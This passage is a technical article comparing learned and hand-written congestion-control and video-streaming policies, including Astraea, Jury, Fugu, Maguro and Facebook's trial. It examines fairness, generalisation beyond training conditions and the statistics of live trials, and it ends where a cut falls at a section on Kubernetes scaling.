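The slowest link on a path is its bottleneck. Packets that arrive faster than the bottleneck can forward them wait in a buffer, and the router discards new arrivals once the buffer is full. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* explains that congestion control is hard because millions of computers with no direct contact have to share these links in a moderately fair way. Each sender can measure only its own acknowledgements, delays and losses.

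Most senders control a congestion window, the amount of data they may have in the network without an acknowledgement. The window that exactly fills an otherwise idle link is the bandwidth-delay product (BDP):

$$\text{BDP}=\text{bandwidth}\times\text{base RTT}$$

The base RTT is the round-trip time when no packets are queuing. A 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 40 milliseconds has a bandwidth-delay product (BDP) of 4 megabits, or 500 kilobytes. Researchers give buffer sizes as multiples of the BDP because a full buffer of $k$ BDP adds $k$ times the base RTT of delay. On this link, a buffer of 4 BDP can add 160 milliseconds of delay. A buffer of 0.2 BDP adds at most 8 milliseconds, but a small excess of data overflows it.

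Cubic, the default rule on most platforms, treats a lost packet as the sign of congestion. It raises its window until it detects a loss, cuts the window by a fixed fraction, then raises it again. Rules of this kind tend towards equal shares because each cut takes more from the larger flow. Suppose two flows send at 80 and 20 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link. If both halve their rates after a loss and then add equal amounts until the link is full again, they reach 65 and 35 Mbps. After the next loss and recovery, they reach 57.5 and 42.5 Mbps.

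BBR, a rule from Google, estimates the bottleneck's bandwidth and the lowest RTT, and sends at about that bandwidth. Its third version, BBRv3, also limits the data in flight when losses exceed 2%.

Goodput is the rate at which useful data reach the receiving application. To measure fairness between two flows of the same kind, researchers divide the slower flow's goodput by the faster one's, so a goodput ratio of 1 means equal shares. For $n$ flows with throughputs $x_i$, they often use the Jain index:

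$$J=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The Jain index also equals 1 when all shares are equal, but it stays closer to 1 than the goodput ratio when they are unequal. For example, two flows at 60 and 40 Mbps have a goodput ratio of 0.67 and a Jain index of 0.96.

### Real software on an artificial link

An emulated network runs real networking software over an artificial link. In *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) used emulation to collect training data for a policy called Sage. They point out that the operating system's code and the packets were real, so the data included effects such as delays inside the computer, which simulators often omit.

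*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) compares three learned policies (Orca, Sage and Astraea) with Cubic, BBRv3 and PCC Vivace, a rate-control algorithm, on emulated networks. The experiments lasted 404 hours and measured 6,270 flows. One 48-core computer ran all the senders, routers and receivers, while software limited the speed of the bottleneck and delayed the packets. Most experiments ran five times. Sage needed an older operating system, so it ran in a virtual machine. The other methods gave consistent results inside and outside the virtual machine.

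Emulation of this kind leaves out other users' traffic, unplanned route changes, and equipment that limits rates or groups acknowledgements. The researchers also choose the settings. *CCLab* (2026) notes that Mazilu and colleagues used predefined scenarios and did not search systematically for the worst conditions. The experiments therefore show how each method behaves at particular settings, but not how common those settings are on the internet.

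A small detail of the emulated link can change a test's result. Mazilu and colleagues found that the published configuration for Astraea's original tests enabled fair queueing. With fair queueing, the router itself gives each flow an equal turn, so almost any sender looks fair. The bottleneck in their own tests discarded new packets when its buffer was full.

### How the policies learned

Orca combines Cubic, a hand-written rule, with a neural network. The neural network resets the congestion window at regular intervals, and Cubic adjusts it after each acknowledgement in between. Orca's reward rises with throughput and falls with delay, but it has no term for dividing bandwidth equally among flows.

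Sage learned entirely from recordings of 13 hand-written rules running in more than 1,000 emulated environments. It was trained with two rewards, one for high throughput with low delay when a flow is alone and one for splitting bandwidth equally with a competing Cubic flow. Yen and colleagues wanted Sage to outperform all 13 rules by learning from their bad decisions as well as their good ones.

Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, introduced Astraea, which includes fairness in its reward. They trained two to five flows together on the same link and subtracted a penalty from the reward for the spread of the flows' throughputs. The training algorithm had access to data from every flow, but in use each sender uses only its own measurements, including the highest throughput and lowest delay it has recorded so far.

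Vivace has no neural network and no training data. It tries slightly higher and lower rates and moves in whichever direction increases a formula:

$$u=x^{0.9}-900\,x\,\frac{d(\text{RTT})}{dt}-11.25\,xL$$

Here $x$ is the sending rate and $L$ is the share of packets lost. A higher rate increases $u$ as long as the delay stays flat and few packets are lost.

Sources disagree about the maximum bandwidth used to train Astraea. Liao and colleagues list training bandwidths of 40–160 Mbps, base RTTs of 10–140 milliseconds and buffers of 0.1–16 BDP. Mazilu and colleagues give a maximum bandwidth of 100 Mbps. *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* (Tian, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the same maximum, and some of its authors also worked on Astraea. The difference matters only for results between 100 and 160 Mbps.

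### Equal shares inside and outside the training range

If a learned policy shares a link badly under conditions its training covered, the likely cause is its design, such as a reward that leaves out fairness. Bad sharing outside the training range shows a failure of generalisation only if the policy shares well within that range.

In the basic experiment, two flows of the same kind shared a 100 Mbps link. The second flow started after a quarter of the first flow's running time, and Mazilu and colleagues measured the last 500 round trips. They repeated this for base RTTs of up to 200 milliseconds and three buffer sizes:

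| Method | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astraea | Fair up to 140 ms, less fair from 160 ms | Same | Same |
| Sage | Less fair at several RTTs, with high variance | Fair | Fair |
| Orca | Less fair than Cubic | One flow gets over twice the other's share | Fairer than Cubic at some RTTs only |
| Vivace | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Cubic | Fair | Fair | Less fair |
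| BBRv3 | Fair | Fair | Very unfair |

Astraea shows the clearest failure to generalise. Its fairness declined at RTTs just beyond the longest in its training, and also when Mazilu and colleagues held the base RTT at 40 milliseconds and moved the bandwidth outside the training range. Sage's erratic results with the smallest buffer, 0.2 BDP, fit the same pattern, because Sage was trained only with larger buffers.

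Orca's unfairness looks like a design problem. It divided an ordinary 100 Mbps link with a 1 BDP buffer more unequally than two to one, and its reward does not favour a more equal split. These experiments contradict its designers' expectation that Cubic's behaviour and the reward's throughput and delay terms would produce fairness.

The hand-written rules also had problems, though these were unrelated to training data. With a 4 BDP buffer, losses are rare, so two Cubic flows take a long time to share bandwidth equally. The second BBRv3 flow sometimes ended its start-up phase too early, with too low a bandwidth estimate, and never caught up with the first.

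### When only one flow is unfamiliar

The results changed when one flow's base RTT stayed at 20 milliseconds while the other's ranged from 20 to 200. Astraea divided the link almost equally at every setting, even at 160–200 milliseconds, which was outside Astraea's training range. It was fairer than every other method in this test.

Astraea probably benefits here from a fairness penalty that ignores RTT and from updating its rate at a fixed interval, regardless of path length. Its training also included flows with different RTTs. Vivace updates once per round trip, so its short-path flow adjusted more often and came to dominate. Cubic was also unfair, especially with the smallest buffer. With a 1 BDP buffer, BBRv3's long-path flow kept more data in the network and starved the other. The outcome therefore also depends on what the competing flow does, so Astraea's range of 10–140 milliseconds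 is a poor guide to when it fails.

Astraea also coped fairly well with an unfamiliar layout, although its training had used only single bottlenecks. Mazilu and colleagues built a path with three 100 Mbps bottlenecks. One long flow crossed all three, and each link also carried a flow of its own. Proportional fairness gives the long flow 25 Mbps and each of the others 75, because the long flow uses capacity on three links. Astraea stayed close to this split at the RTTs in its training range. Liao and colleagues explain that, for any one flow, traffic elsewhere on the path resembles a change in available bandwidth, which training did cover. In the same layout, some Sage flows took even more than an equal share, and Vivace's long flow got too little.

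### A dispute over Astraea's fairness

Liao and colleagues had reported much better generalisation. They tested Astraea on links of 20–200 Mbps with base RTTs of 30–200 milliseconds and two to eight flows, and found an average Jain fairness index above 0.95 in every setting. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that fair queueing in the original tests explains part of the conflict.

The choice of fairness measure probably contributes as well, because the same result can look excellent as a Jain index and mediocre as a goodput ratio. For two flows, a Jain index of 0.95 allows a goodput ratio as low as 0.63, or about 61 Mbps against 39 Mbps.

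It can't explain the worst cases, though. When Mazilu and colleagues started four Astraea flows 25 seconds apart at 200 milliseconds, the flows quickly settled into stable but very unequal shares, with the first flow getting by far the largest. Some inequality also appeared at 20 milliseconds, which is inside the training range. So even under familiar conditions, Astraea's fairness depends partly on the number of flows and when they start.

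### Competing with Cubic

A new policy has to coexist with Cubic, which much of the internet already uses. Mazilu and colleagues repeated the two-flow experiment, pairing a Cubic flow with each other kind of flow in turn.

With a large buffer, Cubic took most of the bandwidth from Astraea. At 4 BDP, it took almost all of it when the base RTT was above 60 milliseconds. Cubic keeps adding data until the buffer overflows, which raises the delay for both flows. Astraea's reward penalizes delay, so its flow backs off. Astraea's training range included buffers of this size, and Vivace, which involves no training, lost to Cubic in a similar way. This suggests that Astraea lost because of its design. However, a Cubic competitor may also have been unfamiliar, since Liao and colleagues trained Astraea flows against one another.

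In tests closer to its training conditions, with a 100-millisecond delay and buffers of 1 and 4 BDP, Sage lost nearly all its bandwidth to Cubic. This is more surprising because its training rewarded an equal split with Cubic and covered this range of buffer sizes. With several Cubic flows and a 0.2 BDP buffer, Sage's share ranged from equal to about 100 times the average Cubic flow's.

At 100 milliseconds with a 1 BDP buffer, Orca's share of the link depended on which flow started first. The two flows reached equal shares if Cubic was already running, but Orca kept most of the link if it started first. Orca gauges congestion against the lowest RTT and highest bandwidth it has measured, and a flow that joins a busy link never measures the RTT and bandwidth of the empty link. With a 0.2 BDP buffer, Orca dominated Cubic in either order.

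BBRv3 also shared bandwidth unfairly. In the two-flow tests, it took most of the bandwidth from Cubic when the buffer was 0.2 or 1 times the bandwidth-delay product. Against several Cubic flows, it took two to three times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic flow.

### A link that changes during a transfer

In another experiment, one flow ran alone for 300 seconds. Every 10 seconds, Mazilu and colleagues picked a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new base RTT between 20 and 200 milliseconds. They tested every method on the same 50 sequences of these settings.

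Cubic used the most bandwidth, and BBRv3 was slightly behind. Vivace did much worse than both. Astraea reached less than half of the optimum. Half the optimum would be about 25 Mbps if the average capacity was close to its expected value of 50.5 Mbps. Orca also did badly, and Sage had the lowest average. In one sequence, Orca's rate collapsed when the base RTT jumped at 140 seconds, and it did not recover when the bandwidth rose 10 seconds later.

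One input to Astraea's policy is the current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far. If the base RTT rises from 20 to 200 milliseconds, this ratio becomes 10 even when no packets are queuing. With a fixed base RTT, a ratio of 10 would mean a queue of about nine BDP, and the right response would be to slow down. Training included buffers of up to 16 BDP, so ratios this high did occur, but only because of queuing, since bandwidth and RTT stayed constant within each training run.

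The failure therefore comes from both the training and the choice of inputs. Adding paths with changing RTTs to the training data would help only if the other inputs let the neural network distinguish a longer path from a longer queue. Cubic avoids the problem because it doesn't use delay as a signal. BBR periodically reduces the data it has in flight so it can measure the base RTT again.

Vivace's result shows that designers of hand-written rules also test them over limited ranges. Vivace outperformed the methods it was compared with in its original evaluation, which used round-trip times of 10–100 milliseconds. It adjusts more slowly on longer paths, which became apparent in this experiment because it covered a wider range of round-trip times.

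Random packet loss changed the ranking. Mazilu and colleagues held the base RTT at 100 milliseconds and varied the bandwidth, along with a rate of loss unrelated to congestion, between 0% and 5%. Cubic slowed down after each loss and performed very poorly. BBRv3's rate also collapsed, because the average loss of 2.5% exceeded its 2% threshold. Orca, Sage and Astraea withstood the losses and did slightly better than in the previous experiment, but they still used far less than the whole link, and Vivace outperformed all three.

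The learned policies improved only slightly when the base RTT was constant, so jumps in RTT are probably not their only difficulty. Liao and colleagues did find that Astraea followed rapid changes in bandwidth on a recorded mobile link, but that link had a fixed 40-millisecond RTT and a very deep buffer.

These policies' resistance to loss also depends on the loss rates they were trained with. When Tian and colleagues retrained Orca and Astraea with loss rates of at most 0.1%, both left much of the link unused at higher loss rates. Orca's Cubic component was partly responsible, because it can't distinguish random losses from congestion.

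### Why Astraea loses its fairness on faster links

Tian and colleagues ran three Astraea flows on a 100 Mbps link and then on a 350 Mbps link, both with a 30 ms RTT. The flows shared the 100 Mbps link almost perfectly but shared the 350 Mbps link poorly.

Liao and colleagues attribute this to an input that Astraea needs, its own throughput. Flows that share a bottleneck experience about the same queuing delay, so to even out their shares, a large flow has to respond to that delay by slowing down and a small one by speeding up. Astraea learned to do this by using its throughput to tell which response to make. Liao and colleagues argue that fairness should hold for any number of flows as long as this pattern continues across all bandwidths, but training establishes it only for the bandwidths it includes. At 350 Mbps, the throughput inputs are outside that range.

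Tian and colleagues tried to fix this by removing those inputs and retraining the policy, but it then hardly converged even in its training environments. Without any information about a flow's share of the bandwidth, the policy cannot determine whether the flow should give some up or take more.

### How Jury keeps fairness out of the neural network

Jury uses a neural network to judge how congested the bottleneck is and a fixed formula to decide how flows share its bandwidth.

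The network's inputs are the changes in RTT and in loss from one 30-millisecond interval to the next. These changes should be nearly the same for all flows at the same bottleneck, whatever their shares of the bandwidth, so the flows' networks should produce the same output. This output is a range of possible adjustments with midpoint $\mu$ and radius $\delta$.

Jury then estimates the flow's share of the link from its own recent actions. Suppose a flow with share $\rho$ of a full link multiplies its sending rate by $a$ while the others stay constant. Its throughput then grows by a factor

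$$g=\frac{a}{1+(a-1)\rho},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=\frac{a-g}{g\,(a-1)}$$

If a flow with 20% of the link raises its rate by 10%, its throughput rises by 7.8%. For a flow with 80%, the same increase adds only 1.9%, because most of the traffic it displaces is its own. The formula works the same way at 50 Mbps and 10 Gbps.

The final adjustment is

$$\text{adjustment}=\mu+(1-2\rho)\,\delta$$

With $\mu=0$ and $\delta=0.5$, the flow with 80% of the link gets −0.3 and the flow with 20% gets +0.3. In Jury's settings, the larger flow's window shrinks by about 0.7% in that interval and the smaller flow's grows by about 0.7%. The gap keeps closing until the shares are equal.

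An unfamiliar network can still affect Jury, because the neural network sets $\mu$ and $\delta$. A poor $\mu$ could leave the link underused or build a queue, and a very small $\delta$ would slow the move towards equal shares. But as long as $\delta$ is positive and the share estimates are sound, the larger flow always gets the lower adjustment. The estimates are noisy, so Jury averages them over time. It also often replaces near-zero adjustments with large ones in a random direction to make the response easier to measure.

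### Jury's results

Tian and colleagues retrained the learned policies, including Orca and Astraea, on the same narrow range of network conditions as Jury: 20–100 Mbps, base RTTs of 10–60 milliseconds, buffers of 0.8–1.5 BDP and up to 0.1% loss. This makes the comparison fairer than one between published models trained on different data. They then ran three flows of each scheme on 60 emulated links with bandwidths of up to 400 Mbps, one-way delays of up to 75 milliseconds and losses of up to 0.3%.

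Jury had the highest average Jain index, 0.94, and 95% of its results were above 0.82. Orca averaged 0.91, which Tian and colleagues call good. But with two flows, an index of 0.91 means that one gets about twice the throughput of the other, so Orca's average is consistent with the unfairness that Mazilu and colleagues found. Jury's average is below 1, the value for equal shares, partly because the index also covers the time that flows take to adjust when a new one joins.

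Jury flows also shared bandwidth evenly on a 350 Mbps link with a 150 ms RTT and 0.2% loss, although they converged more slowly there. On a 10 Gbps link, 100 times the highest training bandwidth, a single Jury flow used about as much capacity as BBR and had less delay. The retrained Orca used less than 20% of the link once the delay was beyond its training range, and Astraea built up long queues at high bandwidths.

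The fairness argument applies only when all flows run Jury. Tian and colleagues state that Jury's behaviour towards Cubic on new networks is not guaranteed. All these results come from Jury's designers, and Mazilu and colleagues did not include Jury in their comparison.

### Learning from the current connection

Other designs rely less on earlier training. *Mutant* (2025) switches during a transfer to whichever existing hand-written method performs best. *PolicyCache* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and learns a new policy for each flow. Each flow starts with a decision tree (a set of branching if-then tests) preset to raise the sending rate. Once the tree's predictions prove unreliable, the sender switches to trial and error, much like Vivace's, and uses the results to improve the tree. The tree takes over again whenever its recent predictions are accurate enough.

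In tests with one flow, the older learned policies did well with up to 100 Mbps of bandwidth and 30 milliseconds of one-way delay. Outside that range, they handled some changes but failed at others. Among the hand-written rules, Vegas, which slows down when delay rises, left most of the capacity unused on fast links, and Cubic did badly with random loss.

On real internet paths between continents, PolicyCache averaged 1,187 Mbps, compared with 545 for Cubic and 237 for Orca. BBR was faster than the other existing methods but caused much more delay. After a sudden change in bandwidth, PolicyCache's tree needed one to two seconds of new data before it took over, so a short transfer may end before it benefits from the learning.

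## Video-streaming trials with real viewers

A simulator can run every policy on the same recorded network, so differences in score come from the policies. But the recording may leave out things that happen on real connections. In a randomized trial, a streaming service assigns each new session to a policy at random and plays the video over the viewer's own connection. Each policy handles different sessions, so some policies get easier networks by chance. With enough sessions, these network differences average out, even those nobody measured, such as the strength of a viewer's Wi-Fi signal. A difference in score too large to be explained by chance must come from the policies. A trial can also measure how long people keep watching.

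### Puffer

In 2019, Yan and colleagues at Stanford University opened Puffer, a free website that streams American television channels live. Puffer's server picks a policy at random for each session, and viewers don't know which one they have. The final version of their paper covers 38.6 years of video and 63,508 registered users up to February 2020. The main comparison used 13.1 years of that video, in about 637,000 streams over eight months.

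Five policies were tested. MPC-HM is the same as RobustMPC, except that it doesn't lower its forecast as a precaution. The stall ratio is the share of viewing time when the video is paused to wait for data. Picture quality is given as SSIM, converted to decibels (dB). SSIM is an index of how closely the compressed picture matches the original.

| Policy | Picture quality (dB) | Stall ratio (%) | Average visit (minutes) | Change in quality between chunks (dB) |
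|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC | 16.01 | 0.12 | 31.0 | 0.98 |
| Fugu | 16.64 | 0.13 | 33.6 | 0.74 |
| Pensieve | 16.26 | 0.17 | 31.6 | 1.05 |
| BBA | 16.56 | 0.19 | 32.1 | 1.11 |
| MPC-HM | 16.61 | 0.22 | 30.8 | 0.79 |

With real viewers, most of the more sophisticated policies did not beat BBA, the simple buffer rule, though they usually had in simulators and emulators. Pensieve's picture was 0.3 dB worse than BBA's, and its stall ratio was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. MPC-HM had a marginally better picture than BBA but stalled more. RobustMPC stalled least and had the worst picture. Only Fugu, which had trained on Puffer's own data, beat BBA on both picture quality and stalling.

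Viewers assigned to Fugu also stayed 5–9% longer than the others. The whole difference came from sessions longer than three hours, and Yan and colleagues do not fully understand why.

### Why small trials mislead

Only 4% of the streams stalled, so a policy's stall ratio depends on a small minority of its streams. A flow diagram in *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet* (Yan, 2020) shows a total of 7.9 days of stalling in 13.1 years of playback.

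Rarity alone would not be a serious problem. If a share $p$ of streams stalled and every stall and stream were equally long, the 95% margin of error on the stall ratio, relative to its value, would be about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

With $p=0.04$ and about 127,000 streams per policy, the expected margin is ±2.7%. The actual margins were between ±13% and ±21%, five to eight times as wide, because stalls and streams vary widely in length. One ten-minute outage adds as much stalling as 300 two-second pauses, and makes whichever policy happens to get it look worse.

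Yan and colleagues conclude that even with a year of video per policy, a 20% reduction in stalls could not be distinguished from chance. Earlier papers had claimed gains of roughly 3–25%, based on recorded networks or on live experiments that lasted hours or days. Yan and colleagues plot the same trial after a day, a week, a month and eight months, and judge the results reliable only after about 2.5 years of video per policy. Comparing two policies that perform similarly may need even more video, because if each has a margin of error of ±15%, the margin on the difference between them is about ±21%.

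Connections averaging under 6 Mbps accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls, so most of the video in a trial provides little evidence about the sessions where the choice of policy matters.

### How Fugu works

Fugu's neural network predicts how long a chunk will take to download. Its inputs are the size of the proposed chunk, the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, and statistics from the sender's connection, such as the round-trip time and the number of packets in flight. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, from under 0.25 seconds to over 9.75 seconds.

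Fugu then plans five chunks ahead, as RobustMPC does, and chooses the sequence with the highest expected score. Each chunk contributes

$$Q-\left|Q-Q_{\text{prev}}\right|-100\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(T-B,\,0)\right]$$

where $Q$ is the chunk's picture quality in dB, $Q_{\text{prev}}$ is that of the previous chunk, $T$ is the download time and $B$ is the number of seconds in the buffer.

The probabilities matter because a small chance of a long stall can outweigh a better picture. Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds and the last chunk scored 16 dB. A large version of the next chunk scores 17 dB and has a 90% chance of downloading in 1 second and a 10% chance of taking 5 seconds. Its expected stall is 0.2 seconds, so it contributes $17-1-20=-4$. A smaller version at 15 dB takes 0.5 or 2.5 seconds with the same probabilities. It never stalls, so it contributes $15-1=14$. A planner that received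 only the most likely download time would value the large version at 16 and choose it.

Yan and colleagues tested simplified versions of Fugu on live viewers. A version that predicted a single download time had five times the stall ratio of the full one, and a version with a linear model in place of the neural network had 2.5 times the full version's ratio. The single-time version streamed only 39 days of video, which is far too little to detect a small difference, but the fivefold gap is large. The connection statistics are available as soon as the connection opens, so they helped Fugu start sessions at a higher quality.

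Fugu's training is also simpler than Pensieve's. The correct value for each prediction is known within seconds, when the download finishes, so the network can learn from ordinary logs without a simulator. Reinforcement learning on live viewers would be extremely slow because random variation hides the effect of a small change in policy.

### The same network with different training data

Yan and colleagues also trained a copy of Fugu on emulated links that replayed recordings of American broadband. With real viewers, it did far worse than the ordinary Fugu and worse than every other policy in the test. Both versions had the same design and planner, so the difference in training data is the likely cause, making this one of the clearest live demonstrations of a learned component failing on unfamiliar inputs. The broadband recordings had a markedly different spread of speeds from Puffer's sessions,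 and the emulator held the delay constant.

Pensieve had trained on similar recordings, which might also explain its poor result. To test this, Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on throughput recordings from Puffer and ran both versions for a month in early 2020. The retrained version did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu, so unfamiliar throughput explains at most part of Pensieve's poor result.

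Pensieve was also at a disadvantage in this trial because it received only bitrates and aimed for a high bitrate, while the other four policies received the picture quality of each version of a chunk. It achieved the second-highest average bitrate of the five, but on Puffer a higher bitrate did not always mean a better picture. Most of its original evaluation used a single test video, but live television required a version that could handle many.

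### Maguro and Unagi

Later policies trained with reinforcement learning did beat BBA on Puffer. In *Plume*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a new neural network and trained it in a simulator on 40,000 recordings that Puffer had collected in April and May 2021. They rewarded it for picture quality instead of bitrate, and its inputs included the size and quality of every version of the next five chunks.

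Fewer than 6.5% of the recordings had an average speed too low for the highest video quality. A policy trained on random recordings, as Unagi was, therefore spends most of its training on easy ones. For Maguro, Patel and colleagues grouped similar recordings into clusters and weighted each cluster by $1/f$, where $f$ is its share of the data. If one cluster held 95% of the recordings and another 5%, each would supply half of the training sessions.

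Both policies ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, and the comparison covered 58.9 years of video. Maguro's stall ratio was 81% lower than BBA's and 78% lower than that of a Fugu version trained in February 2019 and never updated. Its picture quality was also 0.15 dB higher than BBA's and 0.12 dB higher than Fugu's. Maguro was the first policy on the site with a statistically significant improvement in both stalls and quality.

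This is strong evidence that a learned policy can beat hand-written rules with real viewers. It applies to familiar conditions, because the training recordings came from the same website and server as the trial. Patel and colleagues also trained four copies of each policy and deployed the best.

### ABR-Arena

In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) tested four policies from Puffer (Maguro, Unagi, the February 2019 version of Fugu, and BBA) on their own platform, ABR-Arena. It had servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and assigned sessions to policies at random. Between February and June 2025, 11,156 users in 93 countries watched 510 hours of video in total. For comparison, the researchers analysed 23,236 hours of Puffer's data from March 2025.

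On Puffer, Maguro and Unagi still beat Fugu, but in ABR-Arena their stall ratios were 3.77 and 3.65 times Fugu's. BBA came last on Puffer. In ABR-Arena it stalled about as little as Fugu and much less than Maguro and Unagi, though with lower picture quality. In São Paulo, the hardest location, Maguro and Unagi spent more than 3% of the time stalled.

Fugu was steadier, though its stall ratio was still 86.4% higher in São Paulo than in Ohio. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this steadiness to its combination of a learned forecast and a conventional planner. Differences in training data could also explain it. Fugu learned from Puffer's audience in early 2019, while Maguro and Unagi learned from its audience in spring 2021, which may have been less varied. The trial cannot separate the two explanations.

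ABR-Arena differed from Puffer's original trial in session length as well as geography. Its sessions lasted 2 minutes and 45 seconds on average, compared with about half an hour in the Puffer trial. Every session starts with an empty buffer, so the opening seconds matter much more in a short one. Hoffman and colleagues also averaged the stall ratio over sessions, which gives a short, bad session as much weight as a long, smooth one. All four policies stalled more than they did on Puffer, even on the Ohio server, and session length may be part of the reason.

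The researchers acknowledge that the results are preliminary. The 510 hours come to about five days of video per policy, whereas Yan recommends 2.5 years. A nearly fourfold gap can stand out in a sample of that size, but BBA and Fugu, which tied, could still differ by a sizeable amount. Coverage was also uneven, with 302 hours in Zurich, 95 in Ohio, 93 in São Paulo and only 20 in Mumbai. At the average session length, Mumbai's 20 hours is about 440 sessions, or 110 per policy.

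The viewers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Paid viewers have less reason to leave when the video stalls, so people with bad connections stay in the sample. But the behaviour of paid viewers can't show how stalls affect ordinary viewers. The servers were in commercial data centres, which may be further from viewers than the servers of a large streaming company.

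### An audience that changed

Hoffman and colleagues chose paid viewers because they suspected that Puffer had gradually lost people with poor connections. Their evidence is that the Fugu version last trained in February 2019 had roughly half the stall ratio in February 2025 that it had six years earlier. The policy was the same, so the conditions must have become easier.

Departures alone could have this effect. Suppose 80 viewers have good connections with a stall ratio of 0.05%, and 20 have poor ones with a stall ratio of 0.8%. If everyone watches for the same time, the overall ratio is 0.2%. If 15 of the 20 viewers with poor connections stop using the site, the overall ratio falls to 0.094%, although nobody's connection has improved.

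Faster home internet would also have reduced stalls, and the figures cannot show how much each cause contributed. *CausalSim* offers separate evidence of a change. BBA's picture quality differed between two periods on Puffer, and the researchers concluded that the viewers and networks had clearly changed. (The same experiment is a reminder that rules can improve too. With settings chosen in a more accurate simulator, a version of BOLA cut its stall rate by a factor of 2.6.)

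Frequent retraining to keep up with any changes in viewers and networks barely helped on Puffer. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of data and found no benefit over versions up to 11 months old. Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever extended the comparison to almost 900 days in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024). Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced stalling by 4.17% on average. In some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the old one, and in others twice as much.

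They blame the choice of training samples. Fugu's daily update drew a million samples at random, and most came from ordinary sessions that the network already predicted well. Their alternative, Memento, estimates how many similar samples surround each group of samples and discards mostly where there are many, so rare cases stay in the training set. It discards partly at random to keep noise, which also looks rare, from building up. Memento retrains the network only when the stored samples cover enough cases that earlier training samples did not.

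In a live trial of 292 days, Fugu with Memento stalled for 0.20% of the time and the 2019 version for 0.24%, a reduction of 14% when calculated from the unrounded figures. These figures include sessions that Puffer's own results leave out. Memento retrained the network only seven times, and picture quality fell by about 0.14%. Each policy streamed almost 11 years of video. If the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about ±12% for the difference, so the improvement is probably real, but it only slightly exceeds the margin. The result fits the theory that training on an average neglects rare conditions, and that choosing training data differently can partly correct this.

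### Facebook's trial

The largest published test of reinforcement learning in streaming took place at Facebook. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared a learned policy with the company's existing hand-tuned rule for a week, in more than 30 million sessions worldwide. Hongzi Mao also led the earlier work on Pensieve.

The team trained the policy in a simulator on more than 100,000 recordings from Facebook's video sessions. Its neural network uses the predicted bandwidth, the buffer level and the file size to compute a priority for each available version of a chunk. The team wanted to beat the rule on both bitrate and stalls, but no single set of reward weights obviously does that. They therefore used an automatic search to train policies with many sets of weights and look for ones that raised quality without a large increase in stalls.

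The neural network itself never reached viewers. The team noticed that its decisions followed nearly straight lines, and fitted a formula to them:

$$\text{target}=a\,x+b\,o+c$$

Here $x$ is the predicted bandwidth, $o$ is the buffer level, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The player fetches the highest bitrate below the target. In simulation, this simplification increased the average stall rate by 0.8% and the 95th percentile by 8.9%, so it did the most harm in the worst sessions. But engineers could read and check the simplified policy before releasing it. Yan argues that the difficulty of debugging neural networks is an underestimated reason why operators hesitate to use them.

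Facebook's deployed policy was arguably a rule developed with the help of a neural network. Learning still contributed something, because a linear policy trained directly by reinforcement learning did worse than the existing rule.

| Sessions | Bitrate compared with the old rule | Stalls compared with the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.6% | −0.4% |
| Slow networks (under 500 kbps) | +5.9% | −2.4% |

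Viewers also watched for 0.2% longer. The gain in bitrate was clear on every day of the week, but Yan and colleagues describe the overall reduction in stalls as within statistical noise. A rough calculation supports them. If half the sessions used each policy and they varied as much as Puffer's streams, the margin of error on the difference in stalls would be about ±2%, several times the reported 0.4%.

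A learned policy beat a tuned rule in production, by a small amount and mainly on bitrate. Mao and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the trial covering only video watched in a web browser, mostly on well-connected computers. The largest gains came on slow networks. But the viewers were all Facebook's own, so the trial gives little evidence of how the policy would have handled an unfamiliar service.

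*Towards User-level QoE* (2025), a more recent report from an operator, describes LingXi, which also leaves each bitrate decision to a rule. The rule, HYB, picks the highest bitrate whose expected download time is less than a fraction $\beta$ of the buffer, and LingXi adjusts $\beta$ during use. With 10 seconds in the buffer and $\beta=0.5$, HYB accepts any chunk that should arrive within 5 seconds. In a ten-day test on 8% of the service's traffic, with 30 million daily users, adjusting $\beta$ cut stall time by 1.29% and raised the bitrate by 0.10% compared with the fixed production settings. The standard error on the stall figure was 0.10 percentage points, far smaller than in any academic trial.

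### What operators do not publish

Both companies report relative changes. A 0.4% reduction in stalls could start from 1% of viewing time or from 0.1%, so their results cannot be compared directly with Puffer's stall ratios. Facebook's paper also does not specify the rule that the learned policy replaced, so outsiders cannot judge how well that rule performed or test it against BBA or RobustMPC.

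The more serious gap for unfamiliar inputs is the lack of detail about individual failures. An average over 30 million sessions could improve while viewers on one mobile network or in one country got much worse video. Facebook's breakdown by network speed would reveal such a problem only if it affected a whole speed group. Neither company reports how often the new policy did worse than the old one under particular conditions, or how its performance changed in the months after the test. Companies also have little reason to publish results for learned policies they abandoned, so the published trials probably overstate how often learning succeeds in production.

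## Benchmarks against well-tuned rules: server scaling, optical networks and queues

A learned policy can beat a rule simply because nobody tuned the rule. Facebook's trial did not rule out this possibility. Researchers have tested reported gains in server scaling and optical networks by tuning the rules more carefully. Researchers studying queues have instead built part of a good rule into the neural network.

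### The Kubernetes scaling rule

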